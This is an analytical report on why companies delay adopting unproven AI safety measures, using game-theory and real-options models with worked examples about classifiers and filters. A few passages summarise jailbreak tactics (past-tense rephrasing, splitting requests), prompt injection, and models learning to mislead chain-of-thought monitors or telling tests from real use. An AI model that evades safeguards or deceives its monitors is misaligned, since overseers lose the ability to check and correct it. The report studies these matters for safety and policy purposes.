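# Whether AI developers and deployers delay adopting unproven safety measures

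## What companies decide when a safety measure is unproven

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can adopt safety measures, which are techniques, practices or rules meant to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. For example, they can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or require a person's approval before it acts. A measure is unproven if nobody has established how it affects harm outside the laboratory, even if it did well in tests. Companies often have to decide on a measure while it is still unproven. They can adopt it now, try it on a limited scale, or wait.

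For example, since mid-2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run a classifier (a separate model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) to detect and block answers related to bioweapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the cost at close to 5% of total inference costs (the costs of running a trained model to answer users) for some models. Some other developers have installed classifiers too, he writes, but not all have, and nothing requires a company to keep one. A developer without such a filter could install one across its whole service, or it could wait a year while others pay for theirs and see what results they get.

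Companies can also take a middle course by running a limited trial, which can require fairly little effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a "shadow deployment" of a later generation of Claude's filters, in which the filter processed real traffic without acting on it. The trial covered queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A light first check passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second, heavier classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. A month was enough to learn how often the filter would refuse queries, but it could hardly show whether the filter would ever stop a real attack.

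### Who decides, and what a measure costs

Both AI developers and deployers face this choice. Developers train models and control the original training data and the safety training that every customer's copy starts from. Deployers put AI systems to use, whether or not they trained the model. They can sometimes train the model further on their own data. They can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, keep a person in charge of risky decisions, or limit what the system can access ("sandboxing").

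The company that could adopt a safety measure is not always the one that suffers without it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a case in which several travel agencies rent the same chatbot. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety training. Each agency then bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers. Tsoy assumes that the agency takes the blame if the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer gains from a safer chatbot only through the fees it can charge. Those fees do not return the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. The analysis covers everyday errors like this one and excludes catastrophes.

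The best cost figures are for computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of the Claude filters, reported that the filters added 23.7% to inference computing. Amodei's figure is about 5%, which suggests that the overhead fell steeply within a year or so, although both numbers come from the company that sells the model and may not measure quite the same thing. For a company that spends $100 million a month on inference, the difference would be nearly $19 million a month. Falling costs give a company a reason to wait even if it has no doubt that the measure works.

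Refusals of harmless requests are another drawback. The first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The December trial's rate of 0.05% is a share of all queries, so the two are not exactly comparable, but it would still mean 5,000 refusals a day on a service with ten million daily queries.

Other measures make AI systems slower or less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives several examples. A human reviewer cannot keep up with a chat service that has millions of users. A sandboxed agent cannot do some of the jobs customers want. "Unlearning", which trains a model to lose knowledge of a dangerous field, also prevents some legitimate uses of that knowledge.

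There is much less evidence on lost customers. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals, but this warning is about delays, and there seem to be no public figures on customers who left because of a safeguard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the possible loss of a first-mover advantage, the extra profit a firm earns by releasing a product before its rivals, as a cost of responsible development, but concedes that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also mentions a commercial reason for caution, which is that a risky release can damage users' trust and the company's reputation.

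### Why proof is slow to come

Serious harms are so rare that it is hard to tell from outcomes whether a safety measure prevents them. Amodei would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he still wants a bioweapon filter because the motive for an attack "only has to materialize once". In most years, a developer with a filter and a developer without one will probably both record no attacks, and even a long period without attacks is hard to interpret. A deployer can much more easily measure whether a safeguard reduces rude or mistaken chatbot answers, because those happen often enough to count.

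Attackers also adapt. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks that made leading models break their developers' rules. Some methods are simple, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Developers can train a model to resist an attack once they have examples of it, but attackers then look for another, so a good test result shows only how the model handled the attacks used at the time. By developers' own reports, the success rate of one common attack, prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads), fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

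A safeguard that works on one model may fail on a more capable successor, and Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to predict when that will happen. This is partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over. A safeguard can also alter what it measures. For example, some developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of harmful plans. If they then train the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead the monitor. By the time a company has convincing evidence that a safeguard works on one model, it may be selling a different one.

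Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of the real-world effectiveness of safety measures already in use "remains limited". They attribute this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which makes it hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on the long-term effects. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks.

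This judgment concerns the evidence and does not mean that the measures fail. The same review rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, and considers filtering training data effective against some dangerous capabilities. Adoption also doesn't seem to follow proof very closely. Nearly all leading models go through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and teach it to resist, although attackers keep getting past it. Companies evidently adopt some measures without waiting for proof, so missing proof cannot by itself explain why they hold back on others.

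### Delaying a measure and delaying a model

Delaying a model and delaying its safety measure are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite effects on safety. A company that holds back a new model until its filter is ready has more time to test the filter. If it instead releases the model on schedule and adds the filter six months later, the public is exposed to the unfiltered model until then.

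Most published work on timing in AI concerns the pace of development or the release of models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), competing labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Using inputs from a scenario, which Gan does not offer as estimates, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Each lab's safety effort stays fixed throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose any speed from a full pause to a full race while safety knowledge advances at a constant rate that neither controls. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) covers when to release a model while software patches spread. None of these papers models a firm that is unsure whether a particular safeguard works.

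Older race models include a choice about precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each team either follows safety precautions at a cost or ignores them, and a team that ignores them risks a disaster and may also lose its market if someone finds out. The teams know what the precautions are worth, so they have nothing to learn by waiting. Tsoy's travel agencies also have nothing to learn by waiting, because they know how much accident costs fall as safety training increases.

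The closest match to the choice between adopting, trying and waiting comes from work on a different purchase. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, writing from a venture capital firm, models a company deciding whether to bring AI into its own operations. It can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait one period. Waiting is worth $W$ and a pilot is worth $P$:

$$W = \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(AkM - I,\ 0)\big]$$

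$$P = -p + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A(k+\ell)M - I,\ 0)\big]$$

$M$ is the quality of the AI available in the next period, $k$ is the company's skill in using it, $A$ is the scale of the business at stake, and $I$ is the unrecoverable cost of full deployment. The pilot costs $p$ and adds $\ell$ to the company's skill. $\delta$ is the weight the company gives to next period's money, and the zero appears because the company can still choose not to deploy. Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of the pilot shows that the pilot is better exactly when the discounted value of the extra skill exceeds $p$.

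Tewari's model would need changes to fit a safeguard. The company in the model has no rivals to watch. It learns $M$ by waiting one period, whereas a company that waits on a bioweapon filter learns nothing unless somebody runs one and releases the results. The company in the model also keeps the whole gain from a good decision, while much of the harm a filter prevents would have affected people outside the company.

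*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises research from 2015 that treats spending on computer security as an option a firm can exercise later. In that research, greater uncertainty makes delaying the spending more valuable, and firms that share information delay it less.

No preprint on the main server for computer science seems to model several firms choosing when to adopt a safety measure of unknown effect while watching one another. An economics journal or working-paper series may contain such a model. Direct evidence was also scarce in 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* described studies of safety investment in the AI market as "currently lacking". The case for or against strategic delay (waiting because of what a firm expects others to do or reveal) therefore rests largely on theory and evidence from other fields.

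### Three ideas from economics, and four views

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. When an AI system produces a fake intimate image, the victim bears a cost that the developer mostly does not. A company that tests a filter and makes the results public spares its rivals from having to test it themselves, a benefit economists call an information externality. A rival that delays its own trial to wait for those results is free-riding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that spillovers of this general kind may leave exploratory AI safety research in short supply. But spillovers don't always lead to too little experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyses a game in which players see one another's experiments but not the outcomes. They never experiment too little, and may experiment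 too much, because one player's experiment can encourage another's.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two developers both run bioweapon classifiers, and each could save 5% of its inference costs by switching its classifier off without customers noticing. If each gains by switching off whatever the other does, the equilibrium is that both switch off, even if both would prefer to keep both classifiers running. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei fears an outcome of this kind.

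Discounting means giving less weight to money or harm the further off it lies. Gan assumes a rate of 0.25% a month, at which a dollar due in a year is worth about 97 cents today. The costs of a safeguard begin when it goes live, but the harm it prevents may have been years away, so a company that discounts heavily will find adoption less attractive. But discounting also counts against waiting when the measure is likely to bring benefits soon, because each month of delay postpones them. The company has to weigh that loss against the option value of waiting, which is what it gains by keeping the decision open until more is known.

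Four views describe how companies respond to unproven safety measures. The first is that firms wait for others to test a measure, because each can learn from a rival's trial without paying for it. The second is that waiting for evidence is sound, since a hasty measure may waste money, cause harm or be hard to undo. The third is that cost and competition cause the delay, so companies will hold back even from measures that plainly work. The fourth is that leading developers adopt measures early, for reasons such as reputation or fear of a disaster, and the rest of the industry follows.

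## The view that firms wait for others to test first

On the free-riding view, the chance to learn from a rival's trial is enough to make a firm delay adopting a safety measure, so trials start late and some never start. This can happen even when firms are neither reckless nor short of money, and even when they expect the measure to work.

AI developers have had opportunities to learn in this way. A rival that waited while Anthropic ran its first classifiers could use the published figures on computing costs and refusals without paying to run the expensive version itself. It isn't publicly known whether any developer waited for this reason.

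### A game with two firms

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two firms are considering the same filter, which works with probability 0.5. Installing it costs 3, which a firm cannot get back, and a filter that works is worth 10 to the firm that runs it. There are two periods, and payoffs in the second are multiplied by 0.9. If either firm installs the filter in the first period, both firms know by the second whether it works. Neither firm wins or loses customers because of what the other does.

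A firm that adopts at once expects a net gain of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, whatever its rival does. A firm that waits while its rival adopts will install the filter only if the trial succeeds, so it has a one-in-two chance of a net gain of 7, one period late, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 7 = 3.15. If both wait, neither has learned anything by the second period. Adopting is still worth 2 and waiting longer would gain them nothing, so both adopt, and each gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

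| A firm's own payoff | Rival adopts now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 3.15 | 1.8 |

A firm with no rival to watch would adopt the filter at once, because 2 is more than 1.8. These two firms hesitate only because each might see the other's result, so free-riding is different from the complaint that safety measures cost too much.

A firm does better by 1.15 if it waits when its rival adopts, and by 0.2 if it adopts when its rival waits. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one firm leads and the other follows. Each firm would prefer to follow, and the game does not determine which one must lead.

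Firms that cannot settle it may end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each adopts with some probability $q$. A firm is willing to leave its choice to chance only if adopting and waiting are worth the same to it:

$$2 = 3.15q + 1.8(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 0.2/1.35$, so each firm adopts at once with a probability of about 15%. The chance that neither starts is $(1 - q)^2$, or about 73%. Exactly one firm starts about 25% of the time, and both start about 2% of the time.

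The 0.2 is what a firm loses by putting off a project worth 2 for one period. The 1.35 is what it expects to save by not buying a filter that turns out to fail (0.9 × 0.5 × 3). With $p$ for the chance that the measure works, $V$ for its value, $C$ for its cost and $\delta$ for the weight on the next period, the general formula is:

$$q = \frac{(1-\delta)(pV - C)}{\delta(1-p)C}$$

The formula applies as long as it gives a number between 0 and 1. Here the possible saving is almost seven times the cost of delay, which is why so few firms start.

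The two firms' joint payoff is highest, at 5.15, when exactly one adopts immediately, compared with 4 if both do and 3.6 if neither does. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm expects a payoff of 2, the same as it would get by ignoring its rival, so on average the chance to learn from each other gains them nothing. If both firms had to adopt immediately with the same probability, their joint payoff would be highest when that probability was about 57%.

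These totals include only the firms' own gains. If a working filter also protects people outside the firms, the loss from waiting is larger than 0.2 per firm. But the delay in this game lasts at most one period, and a firm gives up on the filter only after a trial has failed. The free-riding view therefore needs a further assumption to explain why a good measure might never be adopted.

### Two oil companies and one field

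Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, use oil exploration to model why firms might wait for others to test first. The US government leases neighbouring offshore tracts to different companies. Each company has its own seismic survey, but only an exploratory well can show whether there is oil. A company that does not drill within about five years loses its lease. Each company would like its neighbour to drill first, since one well reveals a lot about both tracts.

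The model has two firms, each with a tract, and two periods. Both tracts hold the same unknown amount of oil. Each firm privately sees a signal from its survey, and a higher signal means a large deposit is more likely. If one firm drills in the first period, the other sees the result and can then decide without risk. Each firm's best plan is to drill at once if its signal is above a cut-off and to wait otherwise. There is always exactly one equilibrium in which both firms use the same cut-off. Equilibria in which one firm leads and the other follows can also exist.

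This makes the mixed equilibrium of the filter game easier to believe, because no firm has to choose at random. A firm with a good survey drills and a firm with a mediocre one waits, but the neighbour cannot see the survey and has to treat the decision as a matter of chance. Santugini (2009), in *Step-by-Step Explanation of Hendricks and Kovenock (1989)'s Model of Social Learning*, works through a close variant and proves that the cut-off for drilling immediately is higher than the signal at which drilling would break even, so some firms wait that would have drilled immediately if they had no neighbour.

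The firms can drill too much or too little. When both have good surveys, they may drill at the same time and pay for two wells when one would have taught them enough. When both surveys are middling, both firms may wait, and this can do more harm than delaying a well by one period. Each firm takes the other's inactivity as a sign of a poor survey, so both become too pessimistic and let their leases expire, even though the two surveys together would have justified a well. Hendricks and Kovenock show that this can happen when drilling looks unprofitable before anyone has seen a survey. They expect it to be common because most tracts contain no oil.

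The same could happen with a safeguard. Suppose two developers each test a new filter in-house, get mildly encouraging results, and keep them private. Neither deploys the filter, and after a year each concludes that the other's tests must have gone badly, so both drop the project. If the model applies to safeguards, this kind of neglect should mostly affect measures that looked doubtful from the start. For measures that most firms expect to work, duplicated effort is the more likely problem.

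In the filter game, both firms would gain if the follower paid the leader 0.575, as each would end up with 2.575 instead of 2. Hendricks and Kovenock examine a similar deal, in which one firm has the right to drill second and can offer to buy the other's lease. The buyer has a reason to hide a good survey, since revealing it would raise the price. They find no equilibrium in which the buyer discloses everything, but they find one in which it discloses nothing and offers almost nothing for the lease. The other firm then sells only if it had no plans to drill first. Bargaining of this kind can correct too little drilling but not too much. AI developers are worse placed to bargain, as none has a recognised right to go second and there is no lease to sell.

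The model depends on two assumptions that matter for AI. One is that moving first brings little advantage compared with the gain from following, which Hendricks and Kovenock say is not always true. The other is that one firm's well shows the others whether drilling is worthwhile. In Santugini's variant, a firm sees only whether its neighbour invested, not the outcome. Waiting is worth less as a result, so firms are more likely to invest at once than in the original model. Adopting a filter against rare attacks is closer to this variant, while refusal rates and computing costs are more like the oil well because they become clear within weeks.

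Hendricks and Porter later modelled offshore drilling as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) studied the same incentive in British waters.

Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes similar models for new technology in general. One, by Mariotti from 1992, is very close to the filter game. The first adoption reveals the technology's true quality, so every firm prefers the others to move first, although each loses something by waiting. In the mixed equilibrium that Mariotti studies, a firm has a positive probability of never adopting. In a 1995 model by Kapur, which Hoppe also covers, each adoption gives only a partial signal of quality. When one firm adopts, the others update their beliefs and start waiting for the next one,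 so a single pioneer would not be enough to end the delay.

### Repeated trials with public results

A developer can run a filter for a month, stop, and try again later, whereas an oil company either drills a well or doesn't. Economists usually study repeated trials with a model called the "two-armed bandit", named after the slot machine. In each round, a player chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose quality is unknown. Players can learn about the risky option only if somebody tries it.

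In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) model many players who face the same bandit problem and learn from each other's current experiments. Because the information is a public good, players are tempted to leave the experimenting to others. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing force, now called the encouragement effect. A player who expects others to experiment later has a reason to experiment more today, because doing so brings their results sooner. For example, a developer might publish a promising trial partly in the hope that rivals will run larger ones it can learn from.

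Keller, Rady and Cripps introduced a simpler version in 2005 that many later papers use. In its basic form, a single success proves that the risky option is good, while each failure makes the players a little more pessimistic. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, analyse a form of this game in which two players take turns. A trial costs $c$. If the measure is good, a trial pays $m$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise nothing. If it is bad, it never pays. After a failed trial, a belief $p$ that the measure is good falls to

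$$\frac{p(1-\lambda)}{p(1-\lambda) + 1 - p}$$

A player on its own keeps trying until its belief drops below

$$p^* = \frac{c(1-\delta)}{c(1-\delta) + g\,(1-\delta(1-\lambda))}$$

where $g = \lambda m - c$ is the average profit per trial from a good measure and $\delta$ is again the weight on the next period.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trial costs 1, a good measure pays 10 in one trial out of five, and $\delta$ is 0.9. The firms start out 50% confident that the measure is good. Their confidence falls to 44% after one failure, 25% after five and 17% after seven. The threshold $p^*$ is about 26%, so a firm on its own gives up after five failures. A planner who cared about both firms' profits would use a threshold of about 18% and give up after seven. If two firms can see each other's results and every trial fails, they run five trials between them, the same number as one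 firm alone. Renault and colleagues show that this holds in every equilibrium of the game with public results. The equilibria differ only in who runs which trial and when.

So free-riding here makes the firms give up too early rather than stopping the first trial. This failure is harder to notice from outside than the one in the filter game, because a safeguard that needed a sixth or seventh attempt would look like one that several companies had tried and sensibly dropped.

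The result depends on the firms taking turns in separate rounds. In models where firms can act at any moment, some equilibria overcome free-riding, according to *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, the 2025 version of the Renault paper. In those equilibria, firms respond to each other's past conduct as well as to the current evidence. For example, a firm might keep testing only as long as its rival does. The leading AI developers are few and have watched one another for years, so such an informal arrangement is at least possible.

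### Many adopters who expect to learn

There are far more deployers than leading developers, and a single deployer's trial hardly changes what the rest of the market knows. In *Innovation Adoption by Forward-Looking Social Learners*, Frick and Ishii (2024) model a large population like this. Its members are identical and get occasional chances to adopt an innovation that is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth −1). Adoption is irreversible. New adopters generate public news about the innovation, and outside sources such as watchdogs may add more. Potential adopters are forward-looking, so they realise they could wait and learn from those who go first.

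The outcome depends on what kind of news there is. In a "bad news" market, only failures become public, as when patients suffer complications from a new operation. Silence then makes people more confident. If the population is large enough, and people are patient and not too optimistic, there is a period in which some adopt and others free-ride on them. During this period adopting and waiting must be equally attractive:

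$$(1-p)(\varepsilon + \lambda n) = r(2p-1)$$

$p$ is the belief that the innovation is good, $n$ is the rate at which people are adopting, $\lambda$ now measures how readily each new adopter's experience becomes public, $\varepsilon$ is the rate of news from outside sources about a bad innovation, and $r$ is the discount rate. The left side is the chance that bad news arrives in the next moment and the person who waited avoids a loss. The right side is what the person loses by delaying a benefit worth $2p - 1$ on average.

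Suppose there are no outside sources and $r$ is 0.1. At 60% confidence, $\lambda n$ has to be 0.05, and at 80% it has to be 0.3. Six times as many people must be adopting at 80%, because at that level waiting is only worthwhile if news arrives faster. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up, then slows again when few people are left. This is the S-shaped curve that researchers have found for many innovations, although Frick and Ishii point out that other mechanisms produce it too.

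In this equation, belief alone determines $\lambda n$. If news travels twice as easily, so that $\lambda$ doubles, $n$ halves and people learn no faster than before during this period. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. Better opportunities to learn from others slow the adoption of good and bad innovations alike. The average adopter is no better off, and an unusually impatient one can be worse off. People who coordinated their choices would always benefit from better information. Compared with them, the free-riding population starts adopting too late and then adopts too slowly at first.

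In a "good news" market, where only successes become public, anyone willing to adopt does so at the first chance. Waiting is worthwhile only if news could change the decision, and news of a success cannot change the mind of someone who already wants to adopt. Adoption continues until confidence falls too low, then stops unless a success is reported. The same reasoning applies to the filter game, where the only gain from waiting was avoiding a filter that failed.

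News about AI safeguards seems to be mostly bad. A filter that refuses a nurse's harmless question, or one that attackers get around, can lead to a public complaint or a paper, while a filter that works produces nothing visible. This suggests that firms can free-ride on each other's tests of safeguards. But the model also requires that the absence of bad news be informative, and how informative it is depends on the safeguard. If a customer-service filter has run for a year without complaints, it probably doesn't refuse too much. A year without a known attack is only weak evidence that a bioweapon filter works. A deployer that waits for others can therefore learn a lot about a safeguard's drawbacks, but much less about whether it prevents rare disasters.

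### When rivals see the trial but not the result

In most of these models, the results of a trial are public. But AI companies can often see that a rival uses a safeguard without knowing how well it has worked. Renault and colleagues study a version of the two-player bandit game in which each player sees the other's choices but not the results. They prove that the players never run fewer trials than they would if the results were public, and may run more.

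If firm A keeps running its trial, firm B can't tell whether A has succeeded or is still trying after a series of failures. B therefore stays more optimistic than it would if it could see A's failures, and keeps testing for longer. Firm A can foresee this, so it may run another trial that it would not otherwise have run, because doing so might persuade B to run one too, and A will eventually be able to infer B's result from what B does next.

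Renault and colleagues calculate a second threshold for this situation by weighing the cost of one extra trial against the value of two. With the numbers used above, it is about 20%, compared with 26% for a firm on its own. A firm whose confidence has fallen to 22% would stop if nobody were watching, but it would run one more trial if that led its rival to run one too. The two firms cannot mislead each other forever, because each sees its own failures, and once a rival seems set to continue whatever happens, its persistence carries no information.

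The stronger result, that testing does not fall far short of what is best for the firms jointly, applies to pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In these equilibria, the number of failed trials before the firms give up is at most two below the joint optimum and at most twice it. In the numerical example, any such equilibrium has between seven and fourteen trials, compared with five if results were public. For some starting beliefs, however, no pure equilibrium exists once implausible beliefs are ruled out. The firms then have to randomise, and are guaranteed only to test at least as much as they would with public results.

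This weakens the free-riding view, although the result applies only partly to AI safeguards. In the model, a firm continues after a success because the measure is now profitable, so rivals who see it continue can infer that the measure worked. An AI developer might keep a filter running because it promised to, or because removing it would look bad, and rivals would then learn little from seeing the filter still in use. The model also assumes that a firm recognises its own successes, which the operator of a bioweapon filter may never be able to do.

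*Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) also models private information. Two firms pay to research a project and then decide whether to invest, with research private and investment public. The game has exactly three equilibria. In the symmetric one, both firms research as fast as they can and each invests as soon as it gets a good signal, so there is no free-riding or delay. As time passes without an investment, both firms grow more doubtful and eventually give up. In the other two equilibria, one firm leads and the other free-rides on its research, delays investing after a good signal of its own, or does both. The follower typically delays when research is cheap and free-rides when it is expensive.

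Kirpalani and Madsen find that having one firm go first is only sometimes best, whereas the filter game suggested that it always is. When firms are patient, they earn more in total with a leader and a follower. When they are impatient and research is expensive enough, they earn more if both do the research, because this symmetric equilibrium produces more information early on.

Together, the models make free-riding a plausible reason for delay, but only for certain measures. It should be strongest where a trial gives a quick and public answer, where a failed purchase is expensive, and where the firm would have adopted the measure if it had no other firms to watch. It should also end soon after a rival reports good results. Bioweapon classifiers don't fit this view easily. Encouraging figures on their costs and refusals are public, yet according to Amodei some developers still don't use the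 classifiers. Those developers may be waiting for evidence that the filters stop real attacks, which nobody has been able to supply. If they aren't, they are delaying for some reason other than free-riding.

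## The view that waiting for evidence is sound

A careful company might put off an unproven safety measure even if it had no rivals to watch. Waiting makes sense if the company cannot recover the cost of a measure that fails, if time will probably show whether the measure works, and if delay would do little harm compared with a mistake. Economists call such a decision a real option, because the company may invest later but does not have to, and it gives up that freedom when it commits.

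### One firm and one filter

The filter from the two-firm game, which costs 3 and has an even chance of being worth 10, can show what this freedom is worth. This time there is only one firm, and a university or government institute publishes a convincing test by the next period with probability $e$.

Adopting now is worth 2. If the firm waits and the test appears, it buys the filter only if the result is good, which is worth 3.5 on average. If no test appears, it adopts anyway and expects 2. With next-period payoffs again multiplied by 0.9, waiting is worth

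$$0.9\,[3.5e + 2(1-e)] = 1.8 + 1.35e$$

Waiting is worth more than 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.2/1.35, or about 0.15, so a one-in-six chance of good outside evidence is enough to justify it. The same number was the probability that each firm adopts at once in the two-firm game. Information is equally useful to a firm whether it comes from a rival or an institute. If $e$ is 0.5, waiting is worth 2.475, and the extra 0.475 is the option value.

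This result depends heavily on the cost being unrecoverable. If the firm could recover more than about 85% of the 3 in the next period should the filter fail, it would do better to adopt now, even if the outside test were certain to appear. Much of the cost of a classifier is recoverable in this sense, because the developer pays for the extra computing as it goes and can switch the classifier off. Removing dangerous material from training data is harder to undo, because the developer would have to train the model again.

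The threshold of 0.15 is also based only on the firm's own gains. If a working filter saves people outside the firm a further 20, its total value is 30, and waiting is best overall only if $e$ exceeds 0.89. When $e$ is between 0.15 and 0.89, waiting is a sound business decision for the firm but leaves the public worse off.

Waiting is easiest to defend when a measure looks unpromising. If the filter had only a 20% chance of working, adopting it would lose the firm 1 on average, so the firm would be right to wait, however unlikely the outside test was. If a measure is promising but nobody is going to test it, waiting has no option value and loses the firm 0.2.

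### A trial as an alternative to waiting

Suppose the firm can also run a trial for 0.3, a tenth of the filter's full price, and learn by the next period whether the filter works. The trial is worth 3.15 − 0.3 = 2.85, which is better than adopting at once, and better than waiting unless the chance of outside evidence is above 78%. For the filter with a 20% chance of working, the trial is still worth 0.96, so a firm may have good reason to run a trial even when it shouldn't adopt the filter yet.

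However, if giving up the 0.3 yields only some chance of a clear answer, and no outside evidence is on the way, that chance must be at least 37% for the trial to beat immediate adoption. The month-long shadow deployment of Claude's filters would easily meet this threshold for refusals, but almost certainly not for real bioweapon attacks. A developer that cares mainly about such attacks cannot learn much by waiting or by running a short trial, so it has to decide using laboratory tests and its own judgment.

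### Wait-and-see spending on computer security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied real options to computer security in 2003, in what they believe was the first article to do so. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues retell and extend that article's example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). A company is considering hiring security consultants for the rest of the year for a nonrefundable $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which.

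Hiring them immediately gives an expected net saving of $440,000. If the company waits a month, it hires them only if the savings turn out to be high, which has a probability of one half. It would then gain 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million, so waiting gives an expected net saving of $600,000. The option to wait is worth the difference, $160,000.

In the extended version, the company belongs to a group whose members report their breaches to one another, and these reports let it predict the savings with 85% accuracy before the month begins. Its best choice is then to hire the consultants at once if the forecast is good and to wait otherwise, which is worth $646,000. Forecasts less than about 72% accurate would not change its decision to wait.

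The company in this example learns by going unprotected for a month and counting its losses. That is tolerable when breaches are frequent and the company can absorb each one, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a developer thinks the yearly chance of a serious attack through its model is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After a year without an attack, it should put the odds at 51 to 49 in favor of 1%. It has learned almost nothing, and it could have learned more this way only by suffering an attack.

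The benefits of good security are also hard to see, Gordon (2007) told a subcommittee of the US Congress in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*. The better a company's defences are, the fewer losses it suffers, and the less evidence it has that the money was well spent. Gordon regarded wait-and-see as a partial answer to this problem but warned that the difficulty of estimating a risk is no excuse for not trying.

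There is some evidence that firms behave as the example predicts. Gordon and colleagues examined four companies that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and concluded that firms raise security spending immediately and significantly after a breach. They take this as a sign of a wait-and-see approach. But a company that had underrated the danger would do the same, so the pattern cannot show that the earlier delay was reasonable. Executives they interviewed also gave little or no thought to costs falling on others, which matters if the public's threshold for waiting is as far above the firm's as it was for the filter.

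### Why fast progress favours waiting

Better AI is worth more, which might seem a reason to adopt it sooner. In the model of companies bringing AI into their own operations, Tewari shows that the opposite can be true. The value of deploying immediately is

$$D = Akm_0 - I + \delta A(k+d)\big[m_0 + \rho(\mathbb{E}[M] - m_0)\big]$$

As before, $A$ is the scale of the business, $k$ the company's skill, $I$ the unrecoverable cost and $M$ the quality of AI in the next period. The new terms are $m_0$, the quality of AI today; $d$, the skill gained from running the system; and $\rho$, the share of later progress that the installed system can absorb without a second installation.

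If next year's AI turns out one unit better than expected, a company that has already deployed gets only the share $\rho$ of the improvement. A company that waited gets all of it, provided it then deploys. Faster progress therefore makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying whenever

$$k \times \Pr(\text{later deployment pays}) > \rho(k+d)$$

This holds when $\rho$ is below 0.4, given Tewari's illustrative values of 0.8 for $k$ and 0.2 for $d$, and a 50% chance that later deployment is worthwhile. The following values come from the same illustration, in which AI quality today is 1.

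| Expected quality next period | Share of progress absorbed ($\rho$) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the installed system absorbs little of the progress, a pilot is the best choice at both levels of expected quality, and its advantage over deploying now grows as progress speeds up. When the system absorbs most of the progress, the company should deploy now. Greater uncertainty about $M$, with the same average, raises the value of waiting and of a pilot but doesn't change the value of deploying now. This is because only a company that has not yet committed can back out if the technology turns out worse than expected.

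Safeguards improve quickly too, as the drop in the computing needed to run Claude's filters suggests. But a filter that runs separately from the AI model is fairly easy to replace (a high $\rho$), so an early adopter could have switched to the more efficient version when it came out. The formal model also omits that progress in AI can make an unprotected system more dangerous. The same progress that should bring a better filter next year may therefore make it riskier to go without one until then.

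### What a failed measure can do

A failed safety measure can do damage beyond the money wasted on it, which strengthens the case for waiting. One such damage is false assurance. Suppose a filter is equally likely to block 80% of attacks or none of them. The developer trusts it and opens the model to twice as many users, which doubles the number of attacks. Harm falls to 40% of its previous level if the filter works and doubles if it fails, so on average it rises by 20%. The developer could have avoided this increase by installing the filter without expanding access.

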